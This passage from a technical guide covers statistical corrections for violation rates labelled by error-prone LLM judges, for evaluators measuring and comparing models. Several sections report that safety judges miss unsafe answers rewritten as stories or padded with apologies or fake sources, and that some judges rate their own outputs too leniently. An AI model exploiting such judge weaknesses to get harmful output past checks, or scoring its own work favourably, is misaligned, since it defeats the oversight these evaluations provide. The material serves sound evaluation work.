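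Having the judge label more test outputs would help little, since even an unlimited number would shrink the margin only from 3.5 to 3.0 points. Adding 800 compliant references would shrink it to 2.2 points. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the references, which here gives about seven compliant ones for every violation. The rule depends on the judge's error rates, so they suggest first estimating those from a small pilot, for example with ten references of each kind.

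Compliant references are sometimes available without any labelling. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates how many scientific papers language models wrote, using detectors that also flag some human writing. It measures the false-positive rate on papers from 2020 to 2022, reasoning that they predate ChatGPT, and assumes that the detectors miss nothing. In the example above, where the judge misses a fifth of violations, the same assumption would lower the corrected rate only slightly, from 2.6% to 2.1%. If a judge missed most violations, the corrected rate would be less than half the true rate.

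### When there are too few flags to correct

If the judge in the example had flagged only 2% of the outputs, the corrected rate would be (0.02 − 0.03)/0.77 = −1.3%, because 2% is less than the 3% that false alarms alone should produce. This can happen by chance, or because the compliant references were harder to judge than the test outputs, which inflated the estimated false-positive rate. Evaluators usually replace a negative result with zero, but they should still report the upper end of the interval, here about 2%, because a corrected rate of zero does not show that there were no violations.

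A judge can also flag nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic gate meant to fail faulty conversations passed all 100 in one batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With a flagged rate of p = 0, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is zero or negative whatever the judge's sensitivity, so the formula could not correct the rate.

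In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate flagged none. The gate's code reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks and never used the judge's scores, so its flag rate of zero revealed little about the judge. An evaluator who sees a flag rate of exactly zero should therefore look for a fault in the pipeline before trying any statistics.

Counting the notes as flags would also have given an unreliable rate, because nobody had measured the judge's specificity. Two annotators labelled a sample of 80 conversations, and one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. If that sample is typical, at most a third of the 125 notes pointed to a real defect.

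The study also shows that if the gate had flagged 10% of conversations with a sensitivity of about 0.2, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed specificity. It presents this only as an illustration because it measured sensitivity as the share of recurring problems that the gate caught, such as 2 of 9 in one batch. The formula needs the share of faulty conversations that the gate caught, because the flag rate is also a share of conversations.

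Zero flags are informative if reference labels show that the judge can find violations. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags none of 100 outputs, the true violation rate is unlikely to be above about 4%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the flag rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions. For a violation rate, it works as follows:

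1. The judge labels all outputs.
2. People label a random sample of them.
3. In that sample, the evaluator subtracts the people's flag rate from the judge's. The difference estimates how far the judge overstates the rate.
4. The evaluator subtracts this difference from the judge's flag rate on the remaining outputs.

Suppose there are 1,250 outputs, and people label 250 of them, chosen at random. They find 7 violations. The judge flags 13 of the 250, including 6 of the 7 violations, so it overstates the rate by 5.2% − 2.8% = 2.4 points. It flags 5% of the other 1,000 outputs, so the corrected rate is 5% − 2.4 points = 2.6%.

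The test outputs again contribute p(1 − p)/n to the variance, and the references contribute the variance of the difference between the two labels divided by the number of references. The 95% interval runs from 0.0% to 5.2%. The people's labels alone, with 7 violations in 250, give an estimate of 2.8% and a narrower interval, from 0.8% to 4.8%, so using the judge made the estimate less precise.

*PPI++* (2023) points out this weakness and removes it by giving the judge's labels a weight, λ:

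corrected rate = people's flag rate on the references + λ × (judge's flag rate on the other outputs − judge's flag rate on the references)

With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 is the original method. The evaluator calculates the best weight from the data, and it is larger the more closely the judge's labels follow the people's. In the example it is about 0.37. The corrected rate is then 2.7%, with an interval from 1.0% to 4.4%, which is narrower than people's labels alone could give. (All these intervals are rough, since the people found only seven violations.)

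The weighted estimate is also easy to calculate by hand. People confirmed 6 of the 13 flagged references as violations, or 46%, and found 1 violation among the 237 unflagged ones, or 0.4%. Applying these shares to the other 1,000 outputs gives 5% × 0.46 + 95% × 0.004 = 2.7%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no labels the two calculations are equivalent in large samples, and that no other standard estimator is more precise if the references are a random sample. The hand calculation also shows where the uncertainty comes from, since one more missed violation among the 237 would have raised the estimate by 0.4 percentage points.

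Both prediction-powered inference and Rogan–Gladen require reference labels that were not used to build the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if the same data are used to train a model and to correct it, the errors look too small and the intervals are too narrow. An evaluator who rewrites a judge's prompt until the judge agrees with people on 250 outputs needs a fresh labeled sample for the correction.

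### How many reference labels are enough

If the references are a random sample of the outputs, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples its variance is lower for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. Rogan–Gladen divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which magnifies the noise. It also does not directly use the number of violations people found in their sample.

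The table shows how many random reference labels an evaluator needs for a margin of ±1 point when the true rate is 2.6%. It uses the formulas of Chen and colleagues and assumes that judge labels are free and unlimited.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.97 | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels alone | 970 | 970 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2,110 | 340 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1,300 | 290 |
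| The same with the best weight | 670 | 250 |

Compared with ignoring the judge, every correction saves more than 600 human labels when the better judge is used, but only the weighted method saves any with the weaker one. When violations are rare, a small improvement in the judge's specificity greatly reduces the number of human labels needed.

Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Their formula shows that when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, human labels alone give a more precise estimate if the true rate is below 17%. At a true rate of 5%, both have to exceed about 0.96 before the judge helps. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier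 benchmark.

In practice, the methods can produce intervals of very different widths. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and only 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with the weighted method, 35 to 44 with unweighted prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, out of a possible 100. The judges were poor, with sensitivity and specificity summing to between 1.14 and 1.46. The uncorrected intervals were narrow, but in several comparisons they never contained the human preference rate.

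Evaluators can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to plan how many human labels they need to detect a given effect. If the judge's labels carry no information, the formulas reduce to the classical ones for human labels alone. Treating judge labels as human labels leads to samples that are too small.

### References with a different share of violations

Evaluators often choose a reference set with many violations, because a random sample of 250 outputs may contain only a handful. Suppose half the reference outputs are violations and the judge again has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The judge flags 41.5% of them and people flag 50%, so the judge seems to understate the rate by 8.5 points. Prediction-powered inference would then wrongly raise the 5% flag rate to 13.5%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would remain 2.6%, because it uses the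 judge's separate error rates for violations and compliant outputs, which don't depend on how many of each the reference set contains.

Lee and colleagues show this in a simulation. They kept the true rate in the test data at 50% and varied the rate in the reference data from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator remained unbiased, while the original form of prediction-powered inference and two other methods did not. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend Rogan–Gladen, whereas Chen and colleagues prefer the weighted form of prediction-powered inference. The results do not conflict, because *Efficient Inference* assumes in its proofs that the reference data are chosen at random, and leaves differences between the two data sets to future work.

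An evaluator can also enrich the reference set with violations without giving up precision. If people label all flagged outputs and a random tenth of the unflagged ones, the sample is still random within each group, so the share of violations in each group is a fair estimate. The evaluator can then combine the two shares as in the hand calculation. This is better than collecting violations from elsewhere, and it also yields examples of violations the judge misses.

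The Rogan–Gladen correction still assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the references and on the test outputs. These rates can differ even if the judge and its prompt stay the same. For example, a judge may miss violations more often in long answers than in short ones, so references made up of short answers would overstate its sensitivity on longer outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the violation rates for long and short answers separately, then combining the results. Using one set of error rates for several models depends on the same assumption, as the next section discusses.

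### A published correction

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) estimated how often two reviewers of the same scientific paper make the same criticism. They used GPT-5.4 as the judge to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms. On 164 reference pairs, it recognized 61 of 70 matches and 91 of 94 non-matches, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. They then used the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the match rate for these errors, and calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling the papers and the judge's two error rates.

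| Reviewers compared | Judge's rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0% to 7.7% |
| A person and an AI model | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The correction nearly halves the lowest rate and leaves the highest almost unchanged, because this judge's misses and false alarms cancel at a true rate of about 20%. Two AI models agree about 3.5 times as often as two people before correction, and about six times as often after it. The paper uses the corrected figure for this headline comparison.

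The sixfold difference depends on three false alarms among 94 reference pairs. The corrected rate for two people would be 5.7% with one false alarm and 0.8% with five. The wide interval reflects this sensitivity, but not a possible mismatch between the reference pairs and the full data. Difficult pairs in which both criticisms concerned the same part of the paper made up 29% of the non-matching reference pairs, but only about 9% of the non-matching pairs from two human reviewers. If all three false alarms occurred on difficult pairs, the false-positive rate in the full data would be nearer 1% than 3%, and the corrected rate for two people would be about 5.8%.

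Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the references included no pairs from two human reviewers, so they had to assume that the judge's error rates carry over to such pairs. They published the uncorrected rates next to the corrected ones, which lets a reader repeat the calculation with a different specificity.

### Errors in the reference labels

Everything so far treats the human labels as correct. Suppose instead that the people who check the judge have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, while the judge makes no mistakes and the true violation rate is 5%. In a random sample of 1,000 outputs, the people flag 45 of the 50 violations and 19 of the 950 compliant outputs. The judge flags exactly the 50 violations.

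Measured against the people's labels, the judge caught 45 of 64 violations, an apparent sensitivity of 70%. It also seems to have raised five false alarms, but these are the five violations that the people missed. Its apparent specificity is 931/936, or 99.5%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives (0.05 + 0.9947 − 1)/(0.7031 + 0.9947 − 1) = 6.4%, although the judge's uncorrected rate of 5% was right.

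That 6.4% is the rate at which the people flagged outputs, 64 in 1,000. Prediction-powered inference gives the same result, since it adds the 1.4 points by which the judge appears to understate the rate. With random references, both methods estimate the rate the reference panel would have reported if it had labelled every output. The correction is sufficient if the evaluator wants that rate, for example because the panel represents users and the goal is to measure how often users object. If the evaluator wants π, the panel's accuracy limits the accuracy of the corrected rate. The range that the panel's own agreement allows, calculated as for any two raters, still applies to it.

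Errors in the references also remove the advantage of Rogan–Gladen when violations are more common in the references than in the test outputs. Suppose that half of 1,000 references are violations. The same people flag 450 of the 500 violations and 10 of the 500 compliant outputs. The perfect judge's apparent sensitivity rises to 98%, but its apparent specificity falls to 91%, because 50 of the 540 unflagged outputs are violations. The corrected rate is now −4.8%. Labeling mistakes make the judge's apparent error rates depend on how common violations are, but the estimator relies on those rates staying constant.

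Lee and colleagues assume in a footnote that human disagreement is either absent or resolved by a predefined protocol, and they leave modelling it to future work. A label settled by a protocol can still be wrong. If three people with these error rates made independent errors, their majority vote would give a rate of 5.0%, and the correction would work well. If all three misread the same clause of the rule, the vote would not remove the mistake.

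It is therefore worth having the rule's author, or someone with equal authority, decide a sample of the reference outputs, including some on which the panel members agreed. The evaluator can then estimate the panel's error rates and make a second correction. In the example, the corrected rate would be (0.064 − 0.02)/0.88 = 5.0%. The second correction adds its own sampling error, so improving the reference labels directly is better if the reference set is small enough.

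### Estimating error rates without reference labels

Some methods, called latent-class models, estimate the true violation rate and the raters' error rates together from the raters' labels alone. They treat each output's true status as an unobserved class. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the best-known version to estimate the error rates of doctors who assessed the same patients. Passonneau and Carpenter's model of crowdworkers' labels is also a latent-class model.

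The calculation starts with a guessed label for each output, such as the majority label. It estimates the true violation rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity as if these labels were correct. It then uses the estimates to compute the probability that each output is a violation, and re-estimates the error rates with those probabilities as weights. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

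Suppose the current estimates are a true violation rate of 5% and, for each of three raters, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. If two raters flag an output and the third does not, the joint probability of a violation and these labels is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.0064. The joint probability of a compliant output and the same labels is 0.95 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0008. The output therefore has an 89% probability of being a violation. If only one rater flags it, that probability is 6%. A rater who often disagrees with the other two will end up with a high estimated error rate, and that rater's flags will count for less.

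Labels from two raters on the same outputs are not enough to estimate the true violation rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Those are five unknowns, but the four possible combinations of labels give only three independent counts, because the four counts add up to a known total. A third rater raises the number of unknowns to seven, but there are then eight combinations of labels, which give seven independent counts.

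Raters A and B from the running example show what the third rater adds. Each flags 50 of 1,000 outputs, and they share 31 flags, which fits any true rate from 3.1% to 8.1% if their errors are independent. Suppose that rater C is equally good, also flags 50 outputs and shares 31 with each of the others. The number of outputs that all three flag then depends on the true rate:

| True rate | Outputs that all three flag |
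|---|---|
| 3.1% | 31 |
| 4% | 27 |
| 5% | 24 |
| 6% | 22 |
| 8.1% | 19 |

C will confirm almost all of the 31 flags that A and B share if the raters never miss a violation, but fewer if each rater misses many. The number C confirms can therefore identify the true rate, but only roughly, because chance can easily move it by four or five. With 1,000 outputs, three raters narrow the original range only a little. Evaluators need many more outputs, or more raters, for a useful estimate.

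*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate both the true rates and the raters' error rates with only two raters. Both raters label two sets of outputs whose true rates differ, such as answers to ordinary requests and answers to requests designed to provoke violations. Each set supplies three independent numbers, so together they supply as many as there are unknowns (two true rates and two error rates for each rater). The method assumes that each rater has the same error rates in both sets. That is doubtful here, because deliberately provoked violations may be either more blatant or better disguised than accidental ones. The estimates also become very imprecise if the two true rates are close together.

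### When raters share errors

The models of Dawid and Skene and of Hui and Walter both assume that raters' errors are independent. If raters share errors, the models' estimates can be precise but wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are violations, but 20 of them use slang that no rater understands. Each rater flags these 20 at the same 1% rate as compliant outputs, and flags the other 30 at a rate of 90%. The resulting labels look exactly like those from a set with 30 violations and raters with a sensitivity of 90%. The models will therefore estimate a true violation rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 90%, when the correct figures are 5% and 54%.

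Adding raters does not help if they don't know the slang either. Four raters' labels give 15 independent frequencies for estimating nine unknowns, so an evaluator can test whether some pairs agree more often than the model predicts. This test would not detect the errors caused by the slang, because the model fits the labels perfectly, so finding them requires someone who understands the 20 outputs.

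Shared false alarms cause the opposite error. The model fits the hidden class that best explains the raters' agreement, and that class may be "mentions a weapon" instead of "breaks the rule".

This is a serious problem for panels of language models. Hossain and colleagues found that even leading judges from different companies tend to err on the same items. If Brackin's three judges of privacy policies were equally good and made independent errors, their votes would imply a true rate of about 15%, compared with 11% by majority vote. But in Brackin's pilot, the human reviewer accepted about three times as many contradictions as the judges did. If the reviewer was mostly right, the judges missed many of the same contradictions, and even 15% is too low.

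Latent-class models are more useful when the raters have different weaknesses, as a language model, a keyword filter and a person do. They also help find raters whose labels differ noticeably from everyone else's, even when the estimated rate is unreliable.

### Limits on the judge's error rates

An evaluator may have some reference labels but too few for a stable correction. For this case, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between estimating a judge's error rates freely and treating them as known. The method finds the true violation rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that best fit the human and judge labels together, but keeps the last two within set limits.

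The method needs only limits on the error rates, but Shen and colleagues calculate those limits from the human labels, so in this form the method still depends on trusted labels. For each rate, the limits are the ends of a range that contains it with a probability of 75%. The ranges are wide when there are few labels, and they narrow as the number of labels grows.

In tests on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a small language model, the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best unrestricted methods. Adding 10% more human labels would have roughly the same benefit. A version that groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and handles each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce. This suggests that accounting for differences in difficulty between outputs matters more than the limits.

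The limits can also bias the estimate if the true error rates lie outside them, and having the judge label more outputs won't remove that bias. Shen and colleagues show that errors in the assumed false-positive rate distort the estimate most when violations are rare. At a true violation rate of 5%, an error of one percentage point in the assumed false-positive rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as the same error in the assumed sensitivity.

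The limits on sensitivity and specificity may instead come from an outside source, such as an earlier study of the same judge. An evaluator can then put these limits into the Rogan–Gladen formula and report a range. If the judge flags 5% of outputs, and its sensitivity is between 0.70 and 0.90 and its specificity between 0.96 and 0.98, the true rate is between 1.2% and 4.4%, before accounting for sampling error. This range is less precise than a single corrected rate, but the reader can see exactly which assumptions produced it.

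### Which method suits which data

| Data available | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Reference labels on a random sample of the test outputs | Prediction-powered inference with the best weight |
| Reference labels on separate random samples of flagged and unflagged outputs | Share of violations in each group, applied to all outputs |
| Reliable reference labels on a set with a different share of violations | Rogan–Gladen |
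| Very few reference labels, and a judge that reports its confidence | Constrained likelihood, separately by confidence |
| No reference labels, but limits on the judge's error rates from elsewhere | Rogan–Gladen with the limits, reported as a range |
| No reference labels, and three or more raters with different weaknesses | Dawid and Skene's model |
| No reference labels, and two raters on two sets with very different true rates | Hui and Walter's model |

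Before choosing a correction, an evaluator who has human reference labels for a random sample should calculate the violation rate from those labels alone. If that rate's interval is already narrow enough for the decision, the judge is unnecessary. If a correction gives a wider interval than the human labels do, the judge is not accurate enough for that correction to help.

A report that corrects its violation rate should include the uncorrected flag rate and the four counts from the reference set. In the first example in this section, those counts are 40 violations caught, 10 missed, 6 false alarms and 194 compliant outputs left unflagged. It should also describe how the evaluator chose the references and who settled disagreements about them. A reader who doubts the specificity of 0.97 can then recalculate the corrected rate of 2.6% with another value.

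## Comparing two models whose outputs are labelled with error

A comparison between two models can be right even if the judge's errors make both violation rates wrong. Many reports need only the comparison, for example to claim that a new model breaks a rule less often than the old one. Such a claim depends on whether the judge makes the same errors on both models' outputs.

### When the errors are equal

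The Rogan–Gladen correction relies on the fact that the flag rate equals (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × π plus the false-positive rate. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, the false-positive rate drops out when the evaluator subtracts one flag rate from the other:

difference in flag rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in true rates

Statisticians call the factor in brackets Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags compliant outputs at the same rate as violations. When J is between 0 and 1, the model with the higher true violation rate also has the higher flag rate, apart from sampling error, but the gap between the flag rates is smaller than the gap between the true rates.

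Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90%, and the true violation rate falls from 4% for the old model to 1% for the new one. The table shows the violation rates measured with this judge if its false-positive rate is 2% on both models, and if it is 2% on the old model and 5% on the new one.

| | True rate | Flag rate, equal errors | Flag rate, more false alarms on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
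| Old model | 4% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| New model | 1% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Change | 75% lower | 48% lower | 6% higher |

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, J is 0.88, so the true fall of 3 percentage points is measured as 2.6. The percentage reduction shrinks more, from 75% to 48%, because false alarms make up 19 of the old model's 55 flags per 1,000 outputs and 20 of the new model's 29. A judge that missed 12% of violations and raised no false alarms would also have a J of 0.88, but the measured violation rates would be 3.5% and 0.9%, which is still a 75% reduction.

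*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators comparing models should choose their judge by J, because accuracy can favour judges that distort the rates. A judge that never flags anything can be highly accurate when violations are rare, but its J is zero.

When violations are rare, J alone is not quite enough for choosing a judge. To detect the fall from 4% to 1% as reliably as a perfect judge, the judge in the example needs about 2.1 times as many outputs, while the judge with the same J and no false alarms needs only 1.1 times as many.

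### When the errors differ

In the last column of the table, the safer model has the higher flag rate. A false-positive rate of 4.7% on the new model would already hide the improvement completely. Unequal sensitivity would have to be far more extreme to do the same, with the judge catching only 24% of the old model's violations but 90% of the new model's.

Reversals also occur in practice. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines attack success rates, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that a judge counts as successful. It cites a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that scored the same attack with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Unless the reversal arose by chance or because the judges applied different criteria,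 at least one judge erred at different rates on the two models. Andriushchenko and colleagues also noticed that both judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

### Style, length and self-preference

Models write differently, and a judge's errors can depend on how an output is written. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested judges built to screen outputs for safety on responses that a language model had rewritten as stories. The paper reports that the rewriting had virtually no effect on human judgments. Yet the share of unsafe responses missed rose by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's judge, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. A fourth judge, Llama Guard, became stricter, and its false-positive rate rose by 6 points.

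The last of these changes is the smallest, but it would distort a low violation rate the most. At a true rate of 4%, a 24-point drop in sensitivity lowers the flag rate by 1 point, while a 6-point rise in the false-positive rate raises it by 5.8 points.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that safety judges are also not robust to additions to an answer, such as an apology or a fake source. Models often apologize when they refuse an unsafe request, so a judge may treat an apology as a sign of safety even when the rest of the answer is harmful. The length of an answer may also affect judges. In HarmBench, measured attack success fell as models wrote longer outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judge error explains the drop, since extra text at the end of a harmful answer does not make it harmless unless it retracts what came before.

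A judge may also be more lenient with its own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models answer tasks and judge all the answers against yes-or-no criteria. For the programming tasks, software tests established which criteria each answer met. GPT-5 wrongly marked failed criteria as met 20 times as often in its own answers as in those of unrelated models. The ratio was 6 for gpt-oss-120B and between 0.8 and 2.2 for the other ten judges.

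GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. A ratio of 20 can arise partly because an accurate judge rarely misses other models' failures. For example, a judge could miss 2% of another model's violations and 40% of its own, which is 20 times the rate. If both models had a true violation rate of 4% and the judge raised no false alarms, it would report 3.9% for the other model and 2.4% for itself.

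*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) cautions that some apparent self-preference is just poor judgment on difficult tasks. A model tends to fail on tasks that are too hard for it, and it may misjudge anyone's answers to those tasks. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping answers by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups with data, but gpt-oss-120B's fell to about 1 in the hardest group. The cause matters little for a violation rate, because favouritism and difficulty both lead to unequal errors.

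HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. Compared with that vote, and after adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100, while Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high and GPT-5 12.5 points too low. The largest distortion, Gemma's score for GPT-5, would therefore have remained even if no model had judged itself. On a different set of tasks, a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

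### One set of reference labels for two models

Reference labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to measure the judge's error rates on one model and use them in the Rogan–Gladen correction for both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The reference labels came from a random third of the questions. For the shared correction, Fiedler used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma a new one without labels.

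The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Subject | True difference | Uncorrected | Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's references | Rogan–Gladen, each model's references | Weighted prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
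| Math | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |

In every subject, the shared correction was further from the truth than no correction. The biology result shows why. Mistral Large caught similar shares of the two models' wrong answers (the violations here), 35% of Gemma's and 40% of Qwen's, but it also rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's. The shared correction treated most of those rejections as real errors and put Gemma's error rate at 76%, when it was 23%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −49 to −19 points, so the evaluator would have been confident that the better model was much worse.

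Applying the same correction to both models cannot fix a reversed ranking. When the evaluator subtracts one corrected rate from the other, the false-positive rate cancels, leaving the difference in flag rates divided by J, which has the same sign as the original difference and is larger. In the earlier example where the new model had more false alarms, using the old model's error rates for both would turn 5.5% and 5.9% into 4.0% and 4.4%. The old model's corrected rate is right, but the new model's is more than four times its true rate.

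Fiedler proposes comparing J between the two models before sharing references. In biology, the difference would have been a clear reason not to share them, since J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In math, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the 95% interval for their difference just included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind when the models were practically tied. A sample of 430 questions, as in the math references, can therefore fail to rule out a harmful difference in J. For this reason, Fiedler treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing references.

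For rare violations, an even smaller difference in J can matter. In the example with the reversed order, J is 0.88 on the old model and 0.85 on the new one. J can also be the same on both models when the error rates differ, because higher sensitivity can offset a higher false-positive rate. It is better to compare the false-positive rates directly.

Using separate references gave more encouraging results, though not uniformly good ones. Rogan–Gladen gave very wide intervals, such as −64 to +53 points in biology. Weighted prediction-powered inference was the steadiest method and used no more labels than the shared correction, split equally between the two models. But its biology interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points missed the true difference of 4.8. The judge was so poor on Gemma's answers that the method relied almost entirely on the reference questions, where Gemma apparently did better than on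 the rest. Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases. In law, the uncorrected difference was almost exactly right, but only because the judge overstated both models' accuracy by nearly the same amount.

Sharing references is defensible if the judge's errors depend only on whether an output breaks the rule. That condition is most plausible for two versions of a model that write similarly. It is less plausible across model generations, such as those in OpenAI's published scores, which the next section covers.

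### A procedure for comparing two models

1. Give both models the same prompts, with the same number of attempts at each.
2. Remove the models' names, mix the outputs, and have one judge label them all under the same instructions. The judge should not belong to either model's family.
3. Have people label reference outputs from each model, also mixed and without names.
4. Correct each model's rate with its own references and report an interval for the difference.

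More attempts give a model more chances to break the rule. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method counted a prompt as a success if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the second used one response per prompt. If a single response has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, at least one of 392 will do so 98% of the time.

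Hiding the models' names is an easy way to remove one source of bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections instead of generated text, so that writing style could not influence the scores. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

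With ordinary text, hiding the models' names helps much less. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that revealing the models' identities reduced self-preference by only about 8%. A judge may still respond to a familiar style when the names are hidden, so blind labelling does not replace reference labels for each model's outputs.

Because both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can calculate the difference prompt by prompt. Suppose that of 1,000 prompts, 35 lead to a flag for the old model only, 9 for the new model only, and 20 for both. The flag rates are 5.5% and 2.9%. The variance of their difference is

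[share of prompts with different labels − (difference in flag rates)²] / number of prompts.

Here the variance of the difference is (0.044 − 0.026²)/1,000, which gives the 2.6-point difference a 95% margin of ±1.3 points. Treating the two sets of outputs as unrelated would give ±1.8 points.

This interval accounts only for uncertainty from sampling prompts. To include uncertainty about the judge's errors as well, Fiedler uses the bootstrap, recalculating the corrected difference for thousands of random resamples of the data. Each resample draws test prompts and reference outputs separately, and keeps the two models' outputs for a prompt together. The new interval is the middle 95% of the results.

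When violations are rare, people can label all the flagged outputs and a random sample of the unflagged ones, as they would for a single rate. In the example with the reversed order, the judge flags 55 of the old model's 1,000 outputs and 59 of the new model's. People would confirm 36 of the old model's flags and 9 of the new model's, so reading these 114 outputs is enough to show that the judge's order is suspect. If they also find no violations in a random sample of 300 unflagged outputs from each model, the judge probably missed no more than about 9 violations per model. The old model would then have at least 36 violations and the new one at most about 18.

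Testing directly whether the false-positive rates differ takes more work. The evaluator would need nearly 600 compliant references from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 5%.

### κ for each model

Equal κ values for two models do not show that the judge works equally well on both, though some evaluators calculate κ separately for each model to check this. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true violation rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. It flags 46% of the first system's outputs and 60% of the second's, because it catches more of the second system's violations and also raises more false alarms on it. Yet κ against the true labels is 0.60 for both.

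κ can differ between two models even when the judge has the same error rates on both, because κ falls as violations become rarer. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% on both models, its κ against perfect reference labels is 0.74 for a model with a true violation rate of 4% and 0.46 for a model with a true rate of 1%.

κ is more informative when two models have similar flag rates. If the judge's errors are equal, similar flag rates imply similar true rates, and therefore similar values of κ. In the example with the reversed order, the flag rates are 5.5% and 5.9%, but κ is 0.74 for the old model and 0.25 for the new one. Equal errors could not produce that combination, except by chance in a small reference sample.

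The κ between two judges is a weaker check because it can rise when both make the same mistakes on one model. Suppose two judges have the error rates above and err independently on a model with a true rate of 1%. Each flags 2.9% of outputs, and their κ is 0.27. If the model then starts using a harmless phrase in 3% of its compliant outputs and both judges always flag it, each judge's flag rate doubles to 5.8% and κ rises to 0.64. An evaluator who looked only at κ would conclude that the labels had become more reliable. A report should give the four counts against human reference labels separately for each model, so that readers can see such errors.

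## Judging a published compliance rate, with or without an agreement figure

Developers often publish a compliance rate, the share of outputs that follow a rule, instead of a violation rate. The two add up to 100%, so a model with 95% compliance has a flag rate of 5%. A reader can judge such a figure by asking these questions in order:

1. What does the percentage count, and under which version of the rule?
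2. Who labelled the outputs: people, a language model or ordinary code?
3. How many outputs did a second rater label?
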